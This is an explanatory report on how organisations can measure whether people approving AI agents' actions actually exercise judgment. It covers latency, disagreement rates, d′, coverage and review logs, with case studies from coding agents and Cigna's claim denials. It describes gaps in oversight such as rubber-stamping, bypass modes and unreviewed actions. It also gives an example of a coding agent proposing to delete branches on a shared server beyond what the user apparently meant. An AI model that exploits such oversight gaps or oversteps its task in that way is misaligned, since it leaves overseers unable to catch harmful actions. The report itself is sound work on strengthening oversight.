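# Measuring whether human approval of AI actions reflects genuine judgment

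## What an approval shows and what to record about it

Many AI systems must submit a proposal, an action or decision that needs a person's approval, before they can go ahead. A reviewer approves, changes or rejects the proposal, and the system proceeds accordingly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software that runs on AI agents, divides the review into steps: the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes.

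Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's machine. Suppose a developer asks one to clean up old branches, the parallel lines of work in a code repository. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks the ones that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The developer clicks "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar request, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent, in which the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

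The click shows only that somebody pressed a button while the command was waiting, not that the developer read the command, noticed that it would reach the shared server, or would have refused a more destructive one. A developer who checked every branch name leaves the same record as one who clicked just to clear the prompt.

### Judgment, attention and authority

An approval reflects genuine judgment if it depends on the proposal's merits, so that the reviewer would probably have decided differently had the proposal been bad. A bad proposal is one that a competent reviewer with full information and enough time would reject. This standard applies at the time of the decision, not to the outcome, since a sound action can go wrong through bad luck and a bad one can turn out harmless. Rubber-stamping is approving without an assessment that could have changed the decision, even if the reviewer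 has a formal place in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a causal taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, concludes that a person who does little more than rubber-stamp automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight.

This definition is hard to apply because it concerns a case that didn't happen. When a proposal is fine, a careful reviewer and a careless one both correctly approve it, so a single approval can't show which kind of reviewer gave it. A pattern of decisions over many proposals can, provided that some of the proposals are bad.

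Genuine judgment requires skill as well as careful attention. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications that use language models, separates ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. But a reviewer who questions everything can still approve a bad proposal for lack of skill. Someone who has never worked with databases could study a deletion command for an hour and still not understand it.

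Authority is separate from skill and attention. A reviewer may see the fault but be unable to stop the action, because the stop button does nothing or nobody acts on refusals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such choices "pseudo-options". It says an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes staying focused on a dull task) and the intention to reduce the risk. Authority corresponds to causal power, skill mostly to knowledge, and attention to self-control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the error must be detectable. It also warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people bear responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

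Some experimental evidence suggests that a lack of authority affects how reviewers see their role, as well as the final decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports don't show that anyone checked less. Still, an organisation that suspects its reviewers of rubber-stamping might first find out whether a refusal has ever been upheld. *LAAF* treats effective oversight as depending partly on the institution's willingness to accept the consequences of an override, and training the reviewers won't create that willingness.

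### Four signals

A common explanation for rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". But reviewers may also rubber-stamp because they are overloaded, even if they thoroughly distrust the machine.

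Nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done with a different proposal, so organisations rely on what the reviewer did with the actual one. Approval latency is the time between a proposal appearing and the reviewer approving it. The disagreement rate is the share of reviewed proposals that the reviewer rejects, changes or overrides. The evidence-opening rate is the share of reviews in which the reviewer opens the material behind the proposal before deciding. An outcome signal is later information on whether an approved action went well, such as a reversal, an appeal or an incident. Organisations can use it to compare the results of quick and slow approvals.

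All four measures are proxies, and each can make a review look more or less careful than it was. Half a second is too short to read a long contract, but an expert can judge a familiar command at a glance, and a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer stepped away. A low disagreement rate can come from a lazy reviewer or a good AI system. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which by itself is consistent with either explanation. A reviewer can open a file without reading it, and one who already knows the material has little reason to open it. Outcomes arrive late, if at all, and partly depend on luck.

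### The invented team

Suppose a review team sees 10,000 proposals a month, of which 200 are bad. The team rejects 300 proposals, and 60 of those are bad.

| | Team stops it | Team approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposal | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Good proposal | 240 | 9,560 | 9,800 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, the share of bad proposals that the reviewers stop, is 60 / 200, or 30%. The false rejection rate, the share of good proposals that they stop, is 240 / 9,800, or about 2.4%.

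Plain accuracy would be a misleading measure here. The team decides correctly on 60 + 9,560 = 9,620 proposals, or 96.2%, but a team that approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time.

The gap between the two rates is much more informative, because it measures genuine judgment as this report defines it. If the team ignored the merits, it would stop good and bad proposals equally often, and its 300 rejections would include about 6 of the 200 bad proposals. It stops 60, so the team is exercising some judgment, but the table doesn't show where. The reviewers might examine every proposal and recognise three in ten of the bad ones, or they might examine three in ten proposals very well and approve the rest without checking them. More training might help in the first case but would do little in the second, where the problem is attention or workload. Latency and evidence-opening are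 useful mainly because they might distinguish the two cases.

A real organisation has only the bottom row of this table, 300 proposals stopped and 9,700 approved. It can sort the 300 into good and bad by reviewing each one again, which takes effort but is feasible. Sorting the 9,700 is much harder, since about one in seventy is bad and the bad ones look like the others. Some of the 140 bad approvals will surface later as reversals or incidents, and the organisation may never hear of the rest.

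This ignorance distorts the detection rate far more than the false rejection rate. Suppose the organisation re-examines its rejections and assumes that every approval was correct. Its false rejection rate comes out at 240 / 9,940, which still rounds to 2.4%. Its detection rate, which matters most for safety, comes out at 60 / 60, or 100%, when the true rate is 30%. A planted error avoids this problem. It is a proposal known to be bad that a tester puts into the queue and blocks from taking effect, so the tester knows which row it belongs to.

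### The review log

The other signals need only good records, one entry for each review.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Time shown | The clock starts too early, for instance when the system sent the proposal, and latency includes hours in which nobody was looking |
| Time decided | There is no latency to compute |
| Batch or single | One click on forty proposals counts as forty reviews |
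| Position in the session | A decline late in a long run of reviews vanishes into the average |
| Risk class | Quick approvals of trivial actions hide quick approvals of dangerous ones |
| Evidence available | A reviewer who had nothing to open counts as one who didn't bother |
| Evidence opened | A reviewer who saw only the summary is indistinguishable from one who saw the source |
| Decision, and who or what made it | Automatic approvals count as human ones |
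| Reason | A refusal over wording counts the same as a refusal over a serious fault |
| Later outcome | Nobody can check whether quick approvals turn out worse than slow ones |

How long an item was shown to its reviewer is hard to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged, at one software company. Its main measure of review time ran from the first human review or comment to the moment the change was merged or closed. This suits a study of delay, but it would be a poor measure of attention because it leaves out whatever the reviewer read before that first visible act. If a reviewer approves without commenting, the approval itself can be the first visible act, and the interval then measures how long the change waited afterwards.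 The study also had to filter out automated accounts, which produced about 38% of the review records and would otherwise have been counted as human work.

Claude Code can export an event at each permission decision, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation. The event records the time, session identifier, tool, decision, permission mode and source of the decision. The source field distinguishes a person's answer from an automatic one by a rule, a setting or a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky). An optional trace also records how long the program waited for permission. The event's listed fields don't cover what evidence the person opened, their reason for the decision or its later outcome. An organisation with only this log could begin to measure latency and disagreement, but would have to build any other measures itself.

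Even the fields that exist can mislead. By default, the event omits the command text, so a harmless file listing and a mass deletion can both appear as one use of the shell (the program that runs typed commands), and nobody can assign a risk class afterwards. The log records a prompt that the user dismissed without answering as a rejection, although it marks the source separately. The most serious problem is with standing permissions. In an interactive session, a user's choice of "don't ask again" appears once as a human decision, and later commands that match the saved rule appear as automatic. In non-interactive sessions, the later matches carry the same label as the original choice, so a count of human approvals will include the same click many times.

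The remedies in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) include documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. A form that requires an explanation only for refusals makes it easier to approve than to refuse. But the invented team would have to write 9,700 reasons for approval a month, and most would probably turn into boilerplate within a week. Requiring reasons for approval only in the highest risk class seems better, though this is partly a matter of taste.

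### Coverage

The log describes only the proposals that reach a reviewer. Coverage is the share of an AI system's actions that reach a person, and it limits what review can achieve. If only half of a system's bad actions reached the invented team, a 30% detection rate would mean that review stopped 15% of them, and the team's table would look the same.

Low coverage can be sensible, because asking a person about every file an agent reads would exhaust them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an approval policy that determines when it must ask, for example before it leaves its sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can touch), uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. Codex also has a mode in which a second AI agent reviews the requests that would otherwise go to the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that sessions in this mode stop for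 human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. Coverage within each risk class is therefore much more informative than an overall figure, but measuring it requires a log of the actions that nobody reviewed as well as those that somebody did. Claude Code's log meets this need for interactive sessions because it includes automatic decisions. The analyst can calculate coverage by dividing the number of decisions made by a person by the total number of permission decisions.

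Coverage also falls because users write rules that let actions run without a prompt. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for some shell commands. About 5% of users allow any shell command. Another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule has effectively given up reviewing shell commands. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of active users have.

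The same report found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 25% is the stronger figure because it counts only sessions in which the user had given up the prompts before the agent did anything, while the 62% combines people who switched off review entirely with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single kind of command. Anthropic published these numbers as part of a case for replacing prompts with an automatic check. In October 2026 it announced that this check would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on three of its plans, which will by design reduce the share of actions that people review there.

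Experience seems to have the same effect. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to give it autonomy from the start, so this isn't clear evidence that individuals become less cautious over time.

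The best data on coverage inside one organisation come from He and colleagues, researchers mostly at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, who followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for output per engineer to double with the help of AI, and by the end of the period about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews also included comments less often. Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to about 21% of all pull requests, while those approved without comment stayed at around half.

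The percentages understate the change, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People at this company were reviewing more code than before, but if the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% over the same period, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The drop in human review seems better explained by the volume of changes, along with a decision late in the period to route some of them through AI review and automatic approval. The data don't support the idea that reviewers skipped the AI's code because they trusted it. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those with the AI label were about as likely to receive a human review as those without it. The data come from one company with generous AI budgets, and the review trends are descriptive,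 so the size of the drop may not carry over to other places.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among a group of contributors that the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Here too, how a contributor works seems to matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change.

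Figures of this kind count only recorded reviews, and people can easily review a change without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review of any kind, and adding up the paper's counts gives 5,350 with a recorded human review, or 16%. The paper cautions that maintainers may inspect a change without commenting on it. The share that humans actually reviewed could therefore be well above 16%, but it's impossible to tell how far above without a record of when somebody opened each change.

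## How long approval takes

Approval latency is easy to compute from the log as the time decided minus the time shown. Choosing how to summarise thousands of latencies is harder. Suppose the invented team's 9,700 approvals in a month fall into three groups.

| Approvals | Latency | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| 6,790 (70%) | 5 seconds | Approved at a glance |
| 2,425 (25%) | 4 minutes | Read the material |
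| 485 (5%) | 40 minutes | Left the proposal open over lunch |

The mean latency is about 184 seconds per approval, but 65% of the recorded time is lunch breaks rather than review. Without them, the mean drops to 67 seconds. The median is 5 seconds either way, because a few very large values barely affect it.

The spread of approval times shows that the team has at least two quite different ways of working, which the median alone would not show. Three in ten approvals take 4 minutes or more, while the rest take 5 seconds. Calculating the spread for each reviewer is also useful. The team's overall figures would be the same whether three reviewers out of ten read everything and the other seven read nothing, or all ten read about three proposals in ten, but a manager would want to respond differently in each case.

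### The reading floor

Whether 5 seconds is too short depends on how much there was to read. A reading floor is the least time someone would need to read the material once. Suppose each of the team's proposals has 120 words and comes with 600 words of evidence. At 240 words a minute, reading all 720 words takes 3 minutes, and reading the proposal alone takes 30 seconds.

The assumed speed is about right for ordinary prose. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The minimum reading time is therefore 247 seconds at 175 words a minute and 144 seconds at 300. An organisation that plans to confront people about fast approvals should probably use 144 seconds, to avoid wrongly accusing fast readers. Code, tables and contracts are likely to take more time per word than the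 non-fiction Brysbaert reviewed.

With a floor of 144 or 180 seconds, 70% of the team's approvals are too fast. With a floor of 247 seconds, the share is 95%, because the 4-minute approvals are 7 seconds too short. In 5 seconds a person reads about 20 words, which is less than the whole proposal. The approval times help explain the team's 30% detection rate. Reviewers who examined every proposal but recognised only three in ten of the bad ones would rarely approve in 5 seconds. The times fit much better with reviewers who examine about three proposals in ten and catch nearly all the bad ones among them. If so, the team needs more time or fewer proposals.

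A reviewer who approves an action in less than the minimum time needed to read the material didn't read all of it while the prompt was open. Taking longer doesn't show that they read it, because they may have been distracted or away from the screen.

Multiplying the minimum reading time by the number of proposals gives a cruder check that needs no latency log. At 180 seconds each, the team's 10,000 proposals take 500 hours to read each month. If a reviewer can manage about 100 hours of concentrated reading a month, the work takes five people. If only two are assigned, most of the evidence goes unread.

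### Whether latency follows the proposal

A reviewer can dispute a minimum reading time by claiming to be a fast reader. It's harder to explain approval times that don't change with the length of the proposal, because even a fast reader takes longer over a long one. At 240 words a minute, each additional word should add 0.25 seconds. The analyst plots approval time against length, fits a line and compares its slope with that figure. A flat line suggests that nobody is reading, and a slope of 0.02 seconds a word would mean the reviewers were reading 3,000 words a minute.

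An intermediate slope can suggest that reviewers skim when they actually read some requests in full and others not at all. If 30% of approvals follow a full reading and 70% follow none, the average slope is 0.075 seconds a word, which implies a speed of 800 words a minute. This mix would appear in the plot as a flat band of points along the bottom and a rising band above it.

Length is only one thing that should matter. A reviewer who weighs proposals should also spend longer on an unfamiliar kind of proposal than on one they have handled 200 times, and longer on a production database than on a test file. A simple model covers all three:

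latency = reviewer's baseline + a × words + b × novelty + c × risk

Novelty could be a yes-or-no marker for whether the reviewer has seen fewer than, say, ten proposals of that kind. Each reviewer needs a separate baseline because managers may send the long and risky proposals to their most careful people. Without it, latency could rise with length across the team even though no individual slows down on longer proposals. It's also better to fit the line to the median than to the mean because, as before, lunch breaks can inflate the mean.

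The slope of approval time against a proposal's length or risk can mislead in both directions. A careful reviewer may spend no longer on long proposals if the extra length is boilerplate, or if the decision depends on one field that is always in the same place. If the software puts a red banner on high-risk proposals, approval may take longer only because the reviewer pauses at the banner, even if they read nothing underneath. The most convincing slope therefore measures how approval time changes with something the reviewer could discover only by examining the proposal, such as a mismatch between the summary and the evidence.

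### Response-time effort

Educational testers face a similar problem. A student who clicks at random on a multiple-choice question records an answer just as one who solves it does, and the random answer is sometimes right. In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort. It sets a minimum time for each question, below which nobody could plausibly have read the question and worked out an answer. The score is the share of questions on which the student took at least that long. A student who rushes 5 of 50 questions scores 0.90.

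The same formula works for reviewers, with proposals in place of questions, but the result depends on the threshold. Wise and Kong set a threshold for each question based on its length. They kept the thresholds low, between 3 and 10 seconds, to catch only answers that couldn't have been real attempts. The invented team scores 1.00 with a 3-second threshold, because all its approvals count as effort, and 0.30 with a 10-second threshold.

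Testers have several ways to choose the threshold less arbitrarily. One is to plot the response times and look for two humps, a narrow one for rapid guesses and a broad one for real attempts. The threshold then goes in the gap between them. This works well for the invented team, where any threshold between 5 seconds and 4 minutes gives the same 0.30, but real data are unlikely to have such a clear gap.

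Another method sets the threshold at a fixed fraction, often 10%, of the average time people spend on the question. This works when most people are trying. In a team where most approvals are reflexive, the average partly reflects the behaviour that the threshold is meant to catch. For the invented team, 10% of the mean is 18 seconds, which separates the groups well only because lunch breaks inflate the mean. Using the median instead lowers the threshold to half a second, which everybody passes.

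The most principled way to set the time threshold uses accuracy. The analyst groups answers by speed and calculates the share correct in each group. With four options, guessers are right about 25% of the time, and very fast answers tend to be about that accurate. The analyst sets the threshold at the response time where accuracy first rises clearly above chance, because answers from that point on seem to depend on the question.

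This method needs adapting, because plain accuracy is misleading when only 2% of proposals are bad. The analyst should instead compare the detection rate with the false rejection rate in each band of decision times, and set the threshold where the detection rate starts to exceed the false rejection rate. This requires timing rejections as well as approvals. The clock should stop when the reviewer first clicks "approve" or "reject". If the measured time includes typing a reason for the rejection, rejections will look slow, and detection will seem to improve with time even if it doesn't. The analyst also needs to know which proposals were bad, and the practical way to know is to plant errors.

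Response-time effort is meant for questions that people must answer before they can move on, as Wise and Gao (2017) point out in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*. Many review queues let people open a proposal, leave it and return later. Somebody who studied a proposal at nine o'clock and approved it at eleven might have a final visit of 2 seconds. Adding up the time over all the visits solves this, provided the software logs each one.

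The timing of quick approvals can also hint at their cause. On tests with a tight time limit, rapid guesses cluster near the end, as people try to fill in the last answers. Wise and Kong found rapid guesses throughout untimed tests that had little at stake for the student, which suggests low motivation. Reviewers' quick approvals are probably due to workload if they increase before a deadline, but look more like habit if they are spread over the whole day.

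### Slowing down when the machine is wrong

If reviewers are checking an AI system's proposals, they should take longer when a proposal is wrong, because it conflicts with what they see. Experiments with automated advice have found this effect. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults a simulated military task. Participants had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and the friendly unit that should engage it. A computer recommended a pairing, and participants could press a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. Across 200 trials, the computer was wrong one time in five. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when it was wrong.

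The experiment compared two groups of 50 people with different variants of a gene that affects dopamine in the brain. One group resisted wrong advice better, checked the recommendations more often, and responded faster when the advice was wrong. The genetic explanation needs replication, but the timing result casts doubt on ranking reviewers by latency. A person may slow down when they notice a conflict, but the slower of two people can easily be the worse reviewer.

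In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse while an on-screen avatar suggested an answer. With an avatar that was right 82% of the time, wrong suggestions slowed students by about 77 milliseconds on hard shapes and 50 on easy ones. In a second experiment, which mixed reliable and unreliable avatars at random, the delays were 54 and 38 milliseconds.

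Zhang and colleagues left 4 of the 36 participants out of their analysis of the first experiment because those four were wrong more than half the time when the reliable avatar misled them on hard shapes. They took this as a sign that the four weren't engaging with the task. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of how people process advice, but they may have been the participants closest to rubber-stamping. The delay was therefore found in people who were mostly paying attention.

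An organisation can look for the same delay by comparing how long a reviewer spends on planted errors and on similar good proposals. A reviewer who takes longer over the errors but still approves them has probably noticed something and may lack the skill, confidence or authority to act on it, while one who takes the same time over both probably never noticed. However, the laboratory delays were tiny, and the tasks lasted only seconds. Real approval times vary by minutes for many reasons, so unless the delay is much larger in real work, detecting it would take a great many planted errors.

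### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such rejections almost instantly. Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared each billed procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and a company doctor, called a medical director, signed off. A doctor who approved the software's proposal was therefore denying the claim.

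According to the internal documents that ProPublica described, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

The Cigna doctors signed claims in batches, so probably none of them spent 1.2 seconds looking at an individual claim. One former Cigna doctor said that it took 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time, or 0.2 seconds a claim. A doctor who looked at a screen of 50 claims for a minute would produce the reported average. For batched approvals, it is useful to record the time before each click and the number of proposals the click covered. The floor grows with the batch, and would be two and a half hours for 50 of the invented team's proposals.

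The volume of denials is harder to dispute than the timing. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or roughly 3,000 per working day, according to an internal scorecard. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than 10 seconds for each. This limit holds however Cigna measured the 1.2 seconds, as long as the scorecard counts denials. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that it does, and the company didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

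The system seems to have been designed for speed. Former executives said that processing a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been cheaper to pay small bills than to examine them. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PXDX cases, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said the process frees medical directors for more complex reviews. Cigna (2023) defended it again in a press release three days after patients filed a lawsuit in California. In its fullest reply, a page listing eight facts about PxDx, Cigna says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures,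 applies only after treatment, and uses simple code-matching and no artificial intelligence. According to Cigna, PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Medical directors review those where the codes don't match, and a doctor whose claim is denied can appeal or resubmit it with an updated code.

None of the eight facts shows how long a medical director spends on a claim. The 94% figure doesn't either, because it covers claims that no doctor needed to see. If the same share passed in those two months of 2022, the system checked about 5 million claims and the doctors spent their 100 hours on the 300,000 that failed. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a person can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a neural network.

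The best defence of the quick signature is that the doctor had nothing left to judge. If a test is only ever necessary for certain diagnoses, and the patient's isn't one of them, an hour spent studying the claim wouldn't change the answer. But the opening case in ProPublica's report suggests that patients' files sometimes did matter. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often this happened, and few others would have come to light through appeals, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

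The California lawsuit is still undecided. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of it in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't challenge the use of PxDx because it hadn't handled their claims, and he also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. He let the other three plaintiffs proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that the process allowed its doctors to review claims and approve or deny them. Drozd replied that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". According to Courthouse News, he also found that treating a medical director's push of a button as enough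 conflicted with the plan's plain language.

The 1.2-second figure is an allegation, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but it admitted using PxDx on some of the plaintiffs' insurance claims.

Two named plaintiffs remain after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August. Later that month, the two sides reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that a parallel class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on October 30 Cigna plan members asked a California federal court to let them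 sue on behalf of 3 million people. The date and description closely match this case. Under the parties' proposed timetable, Cigna's response is due on January 11, 2027. An earlier order scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, but the August dismissal lists the trial date as not set. No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate.

### Quick experts and idle screens

Expertise can't plausibly explain 3,000 denials a day, but less extreme cases can be hard to judge. An engineer who has approved the same backup command every morning for a year doesn't need three minutes to approve it again. The slopes help because an expert should be quick with familiar proposals and noticeably slower with strange ones. Someone who takes 5 seconds over both is probably not relying on expertise. The accuracy method also helps, since an expert who can judge at a glance will still stop bad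 proposals.

Some reviewers do their thinking before the approval prompt appears. A developer may watch a coding agent work for twenty minutes, discuss the plan with it, and then approve the final command in a second with a full understanding of it. The latency, though accurately recorded, covers only the end of that review. If the software logs when the reviewer opened the same files or read the same plan earlier, the analyst can add that time and apply the floor to the total. Without such logs, latency is a poor measure when the reviewer follows the work as it happens. It is more useful for queues in which the reviewer has not seen each proposal before the prompt.

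Idle screens cause the opposite error. The usual remedy is to stop the clock when the mouse and keyboard have been still for a while, but people often keep still when they read. A 30-second limit would cut out much of the time spent reading a 600-word document. It seems safer to leave the clock running and set a generous ceiling, perhaps three times the reading floor, above which the analyst marks the latency as unknown. For the invented team, the ceiling would be 9 minutes, and the 485 lunch breaks would be excluded from the figures instead of being counted as careful or careless review.

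Reviewers can also take their time and still miss the error. In both experiments with wrong advice, people were slower and less accurate on the same trials, so the extra time often wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. A conscientious reviewer without the right training could read every word, slow down for long and unfamiliar proposals, score 1.00 on response-time effort, and still approve bad proposals as readily as good ones.

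## How often reviewers disagree

A reviewer may read every word and still be unable to tell a bad proposal from a good one. Approval times can't show this, but the reviewer's decisions might. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, which for the invented team is 300 / 10,000, or 3%.

Two other teams see the same 10,000 proposals and also reject 300 each. The careful team stops 160 of the 200 bad proposals, while the random team, which picks its rejections by lottery, stops about 6.

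| | Careful team | Invented team | Random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Bad proposals stopped | 160 | 60 | 6 |
| Good proposals stopped | 140 | 240 | 294 |
| Disagreement rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 30% | 3% |
| False rejection rate | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3% |
| Override accuracy | 53% | 20% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

A manager who saw only the disagreement rate couldn't tell the teams apart, even though the careful team approves 40 bad proposals a month and the random team approves 194.

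The rejection rate does limit the detection rate. A team that rejected only 50 of these proposals could stop at most 50 of the 200 bad ones, or 25%, even if every rejection was correct. So an organisation that knows roughly how many proposals are bad can tell from a very low rejection rate that review is failing, but it can't tell from a higher rate alone whether review is working.

Override accuracy is the share of rejections that were right. Measuring it takes little work because the organisation only has to re-examine the 300 rejections, but the result needs a comparison, such as 300 approvals chosen at random. For the invented team, the organisation would find 60 bad proposals among the rejections and about 4 among the approvals. For the random team, it would find about 6 in each group, so the invented team is clearly not rejecting at random.

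The same sample is far too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. With 4 bad proposals found in 300 approvals, all 9,700 approvals could plausibly include anywhere from about 35 to 330, so the detection rate could be anywhere between 15% and 63%.

### Sensitivity

The last row of the table, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Impressions of good proposals follow a bell curve. Impressions of bad ones follow a curve of the same width, shifted towards "wrong". The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold, and d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

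d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the invented team, z(30%) is −0.524 and z(2.449%) is −1.969, which gives a d′ of 1.445. The careful team's d′ is 0.842 + 2.189, or about 3.0. The random team's two rates are equal, so its d′ is 0.

The measure d′ separates skill from strictness. Suppose a manager tells the invented team to be tougher, and it lowers its threshold for rejecting proposals until it stops 80% of the bad ones, as the careful team does. If its d′ stays at 1.445, it will also reject about 27% of the good ones. In total, it will reject roughly 2,840 proposals a month, compared with 300 for the careful team.

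This prediction assumes that the reviewers examine every proposal. The approval times suggested that the invented team examines about three in ten and approves the rest without reading them. If so, its d′ averages a high value for the proposals it reads and a value near zero for the others, and a stricter threshold would not affect the unread ones. Calculating d′ separately for fast and slow decisions would show whether this is happening.

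A reviewer who catches 10 bad proposals out of 10 has a detection rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to both the caught and missed counts, which turns 10 / 10 into 10.5 / 11, or about 95%.

### Small counts

Disagreement is rare in many queues, so an individual reviewer's disagreement rate is noisy. A reviewer whose true rate is 3% has a 22% chance (0.97 to the power of 50) of rejecting nothing in 50 reviews. If 3% is typical, a manager who questioned everyone with no rejections after 50 reviews would question more than a fifth of the typical reviewers. After 200 reviews the chance falls to 0.2%, so it is reasonable to ask a reviewer with no rejections for an explanation.

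If a reviewer has rejected nothing in *n* reviews, their true rejection rate is probably below about 3 / *n*, which is 6% after 50 reviews and 1.5% after 200.

Rankings of reviewers are just as unreliable. If ten identical reviewers split the invented team's work equally, each sees 1,000 proposals and rejects 30 on average, but by chance alone most will reject anywhere from 19 to 41. The reviewer with the most rejections could easily seem twice as critical as the one with the fewest. Rejection counts vary even more in real queues, because bad proposals often arrive in clusters. For example, one faulty template can produce a dozen rejections in a morning.

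### Prompts, plans and interruptions

The disagreement rate also depends heavily on what the reviewer has to decide. Claude Code asks permission for individual commands and can also present a plan for a whole task before starting it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users reject 3% of the permission prompts but 39% of the plans. It took the 3% figure as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

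Users reject plans more often than commands, which makes it hard to argue that they approve commands because they trust whatever the agent suggests. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan. Two sensible plans can differ over matters of taste, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for a revision. Most commands are routine, as Anthropic acknowledges, so users may reject few of them because the commands are good rather than because the users are careless.

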